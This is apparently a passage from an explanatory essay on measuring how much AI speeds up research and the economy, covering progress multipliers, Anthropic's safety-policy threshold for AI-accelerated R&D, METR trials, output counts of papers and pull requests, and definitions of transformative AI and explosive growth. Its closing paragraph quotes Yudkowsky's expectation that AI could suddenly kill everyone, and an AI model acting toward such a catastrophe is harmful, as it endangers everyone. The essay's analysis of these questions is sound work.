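Other estimates from 2026 are much lower. Greenblatt guessed about 1.55 when he considered the effects of Claude Mythos. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's figure that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding is half of research and the other half didn't speed up, a standard economic model gives √8, or about 2.8. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines as people do for the same task, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and the estimate falls to 2.1. Some of Kwa's colleagues objected to drawing conclusions from a single measure, partly because much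 of the new code may be barely useful.

These estimates come from different months, so some of the gap between 1.55 and 10 may reflect improvements in the models. Much of it probably comes from the different methods, since Greenblatt made a direct guess, Kwa counted code and Cotra worked backwards from benchmark scores.

### A threshold at twice the speed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold in the July 2026 version is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

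In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

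Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 that it had. The company based this on its overall pace and what it expected of future models, not on the observed effects of current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic was past the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure when reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9. It makes sense for a warning to let the company act on what it expects, because proof could take months, and the models would keep improving in the meantime. But because the announcement can rest on expectation, it isn't a separate measurement of a doubled pace.

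### AI working alone

The multiplier measures people and AI working together. To see what AI can do without people, researchers could ask it to invent a training method and compare its method with a human one it hasn't seen. If the human method raises a test score by 20 points and the AI's method raises it by 5, the AI has achieved 25% of that gain.

An AI with a low score on such a test could still speed up research a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates the engineering work of building a model, such as writing code and overseeing training, from the research. An AI that does most of the engineering can speed up a whole company even if it rarely has a good idea of its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though some researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

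The test would also not measure speed. An AI that invented a method as good as the human one would score 100% whether it took a week or a year. The multiplier would show that difference, but not whether people or the AI came up with the ideas.

### Who works without AI?

The most direct way to measure a multiplier is a randomized trial. In early 2025, METR had open-source developers work on tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster (a multiplier of about 1.2), but it had slowed them down by about 20% (a multiplier of about 0.8).

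The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker and some developers had little experience with them. But it still gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, including the impression of a twelvefold speed-up at Anthropic. In May 2026 METR called an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

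When METR repeated the trial, more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. In February 2026 METR said this probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If everyone in the first half refuses to take part, the trial will measure a speed-up of only 1.2 times. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who had several AI agents working at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

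Another option is to compare current research speed with past speed, as METR did at Anthropic. This requires no volunteers, but it can't show how fast people would work without AI on today's harder problems and with today's greater computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition uses as its baseline an imaginary company whose staff and computers keep growing at their historical rates. The comparison is clear, but nobody can observe the imaginary company.

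A real company could forbid one team to use AI and measure its progress. The team would need time to relearn how to work without AI, and its members would have to accept falling behind their colleagues. The test also takes longer as the multiplier rises. At a multiplier of 5, the team needs five months to match one month of research with AI. At 250 it needs almost 21 years, and at 2,000 about 167 years.

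The comparison fails completely if AI makes discoveries that people alone would never make, because both the time people would need and the multiplier are then infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't sure how to handle this. In their scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, and they suggest reading that number as a rough average across fields, with the multiplier at 1,000 in some, much higher in others and infinite in the rest.

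An ordinary average of the multipliers is infinite if even one of them is infinite. Averaging the time AI needs for each year of human work avoids this. If the multiplier is 1,000 in half of all fields and infinite in the other half, AI's time counts as 1/1,000 of a year in the first half and zero in the second. The average is 1/2,000 of a year, which gives a multiplier of 2,000. The flaw in this method is that it counts an infinite multiplier as zero time, when a discovery that people could never make might still take the AI a day or a decade.

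## Output rates in science, software and the economy

Researchers can measure an output rate by counting what people and machines produce in a given time, such as theorems per year or software releases per month. Unlike a progress multiplier, it doesn't require an estimate of what people would have achieved without AI.

An output rate can rise past anything people have achieved. If mathematicians prove 100,000 theorems a year and AI systems later prove ten million, the rate rises a hundredfold, even if all ten million theorems are trivial.

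### Transformative AI and explosive growth

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system can qualify while lacking many human abilities, for example if it greatly speeds up a few important sciences.

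In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that most readers underestimated how large a change the term meant. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being through recorded history and found that the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Even so, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found all four existing definitions of the term somewhat ambiguous.

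Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that later drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

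The second measures the share of a fixed list of tasks that AI can do, so it cannot exceed 100%. The first two also require only that AI be able to do the work, even if nobody uses it.

AI can also be measured by its effect on economic growth. According to Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as now. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year "explosive". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. For example, if output falls from 100 to 60 and then rises to 90 the next year, it has grown by 50% but is still below its old peak.

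Doubling times make growth rates easier to compare. If an economy grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The last two rows both count as explosive growth, but the growth rate itself still separates them.

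Economic growth has sped up before. In the data Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson explains this with a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop ended around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children. AI that can replace human workers could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into more AI systems. Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

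### Papers and pull requests

The number of documents can grow that fast without anything like an industrial revolution. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that researchers posted 20,569 papers to arXiv, a website for sharing papers before peer review, in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, an increase of 40% a year. The previous doubling took about eight years.

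The preprint server's volunteer moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", so the growth in submissions does not mean that science is advancing 40% faster each year. Moderators could once spot people who submitted far more papers than anyone could normally write, but AI has made it unclear how many one person can write. In October the server restricted each person to two submissions a month, but it still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

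Software companies have a similar problem with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to merge twice as many within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI, after adjusting for changes that affected the whole company.

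The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed didn't rise. But the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and spending on AI per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. He and colleagues say their checks are evidence that developers didn't game the target, but don't show what the added code was worth.

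Some counts of output were rising before AI could have affected them. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that Python software packages first published after ChatGPT came out averaged 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, possibly because other tools had made it easier to publish updates automatically.

### From activity to use

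Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
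|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI increased output by 30% to more than 1,600%, depending on the row of the table. Releases are the best measure of output in the table because they are closest to what users receive.

The gain shrinks because each stage also needs work that AI may not have sped up. Someone has to decide what the code should do, check that it fits the rest of the program and judge when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues model this with a formula. With the values that best fit their autocomplete data, it becomes:

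gain at the next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A is the factor by which output rises at one stage while human effort at the next stays the same. If the amount of code doubles, the number of finished files rises by a factor of about 1.43 and the number of commits by 1.25. Even unlimited code would raise the number of files by a factor of only 1.59 and, after the four remaining stages, the number of releases by about 9%.

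Autocomplete users had already increased their releases by about 10%, so by this formula, speeding up code-writing further would hardly help on its own. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by a further 20%, probably because they also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized, but it gives a good reason to expect larger gains as AI takes over more of the stages.

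Software also has to reach users after it is released. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people haven't had time to find and try them.

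Counting use instead of releases filters out software nobody wants, but it makes the measure subject to a human limit again, because no one can use apps for more than 24 hours a day. If people already spend as much time on apps as they want to, a much better app mainly takes time from other apps, and total use hardly changes.

### What a usable rate needs

Suppose a laboratory reports 100 findings in one year and, after adopting AI, 300 in the next. Other laboratories can reproduce 60% of the first year's findings but only 30% of the second year's. Reported findings have tripled, while reproducible findings have risen by only 50%, from 60 to 90.

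Reproducible findings can still be trivial, so the unit must also have the same importance each year. One way to check is to mix findings from both years, remove the dates and ask experts to grade a random sample for importance. Grading takes time, but the experts don't have to read all 400 findings.

Cost matters too. If the laboratory's budget rose from $60 million to $180 million, each reproducible finding now costs $2 million instead of $1 million, so the laboratory is producing more but less efficiently. A report that gave only the number of findings would not show whether the increase came from spending more or from getting better at research.

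Dividing the credit between people and machines is harder. Suppose the laboratory's people could have produced 60 of the 90 findings without AI, and the AI could have produced 10 without people. Removing the AI loses 30 findings, and removing the people loses 80. These losses add up to 110, more than the total, because some findings needed both. Any single percentage for the AI's share would therefore be partly arbitrary. Reporting the output of people alone (60), AI alone (10) and both together (90) is more informative.

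### A million copies

An output rate can also rise because there are more workers, even if none of them is more capable. Suppose an AI system is exactly as good as an average mathematician and solves two modest open problems a year. A million copies working on different problems would solve two million a year, but each copy would get the same score as before on any test of individual ability.

A single system that worked a million times as fast as one copy would have the same output rate as a million copies. It would solve each problem in about 16 seconds, while each copy would need six months. Reporting the number of copies and the time per problem would distinguish the two.

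More copies can also solve some harder problems. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem in a year, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a million copies succeeds that year is about 63%. In practice the chance would be lower, because copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes. If a problem requires an idea that no copy could have, running more copies separately doesn't help.

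The same applies to a whole economy. In a standard growth model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output depends on technology (T), labor (L) and capital (K), such as machines and buildings:

output = T × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Suppose a country with a million workers adds a million AI copies, each as productive as an average worker. Labor doubles, so output rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.62. If the country also doubles its capital, output doubles. In both cases output grows by far more than 30% that year, though the AI is no better than an average worker and technology hasn't changed.

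To keep growing that fast, the country has to keep adding copies and capital. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth stays above 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than:

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. They put the cost at around $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, it would be enough to invest 20% of output, as Western countries have in the past. The estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain, but the calculation shows that explosive growth doesn't require superhuman AI.

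### Whether ability shows up in growth

Ability can also rise without much growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists' median forecast for US growth was 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. At the higher rate, the economy would double in 20 years instead of 28. This AI would not be transformative by Cotra's standard.

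Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, get a much higher figure from a less capable AI. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. They describe this as a possibility to compare with others, not a prediction. In RAND's modeling, annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher when AI could fully replace workers than when it only assisted them.

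These figures differ so much partly because nobody knows how quickly businesses would use such systems. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey pointed to slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure. Experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Readers can therefore infer little from a growth forecast about how capable the forecaster expects AI to be.

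Physical work causes delays too. An AI might design a better battery in an afternoon, but a company still has to build the factory. In Korinek and colleagues' model, physical tasks hold back research so much that AI's new ideas raise labor productivity by less than 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They think this is probably an underestimate, because the model leaves out some ways better research could speed up automation.

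Gross domestic product, the standard measure of a country's output, also leaves out some of what AI does. For example, it mostly excludes the benefit to someone who uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday or learn algebra.

People usually care about AI's ability because of its effects, which is a reason to judge AI by those effects. Karnofsky wanted to know how many people AI would affect and how deeply, because this would help a charitable funder choose its priorities. For that purpose, a system that beats everyone on tests but changes nothing is less important than a mediocre one used in every factory. Effects are also harder to fake than test scores, though a company can still inflate a count of papers or pull requests.

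But economic growth is a poor measure of how far AI has surpassed people. A million AI workers of only average human ability could make growth explosive, and growth could stay modest despite a brilliant system if nobody were allowed to use it. Growth also lags behind capability, which matters most if the main effect of advanced AI is a catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, AI could become far more capable than people without growth approaching 30%.
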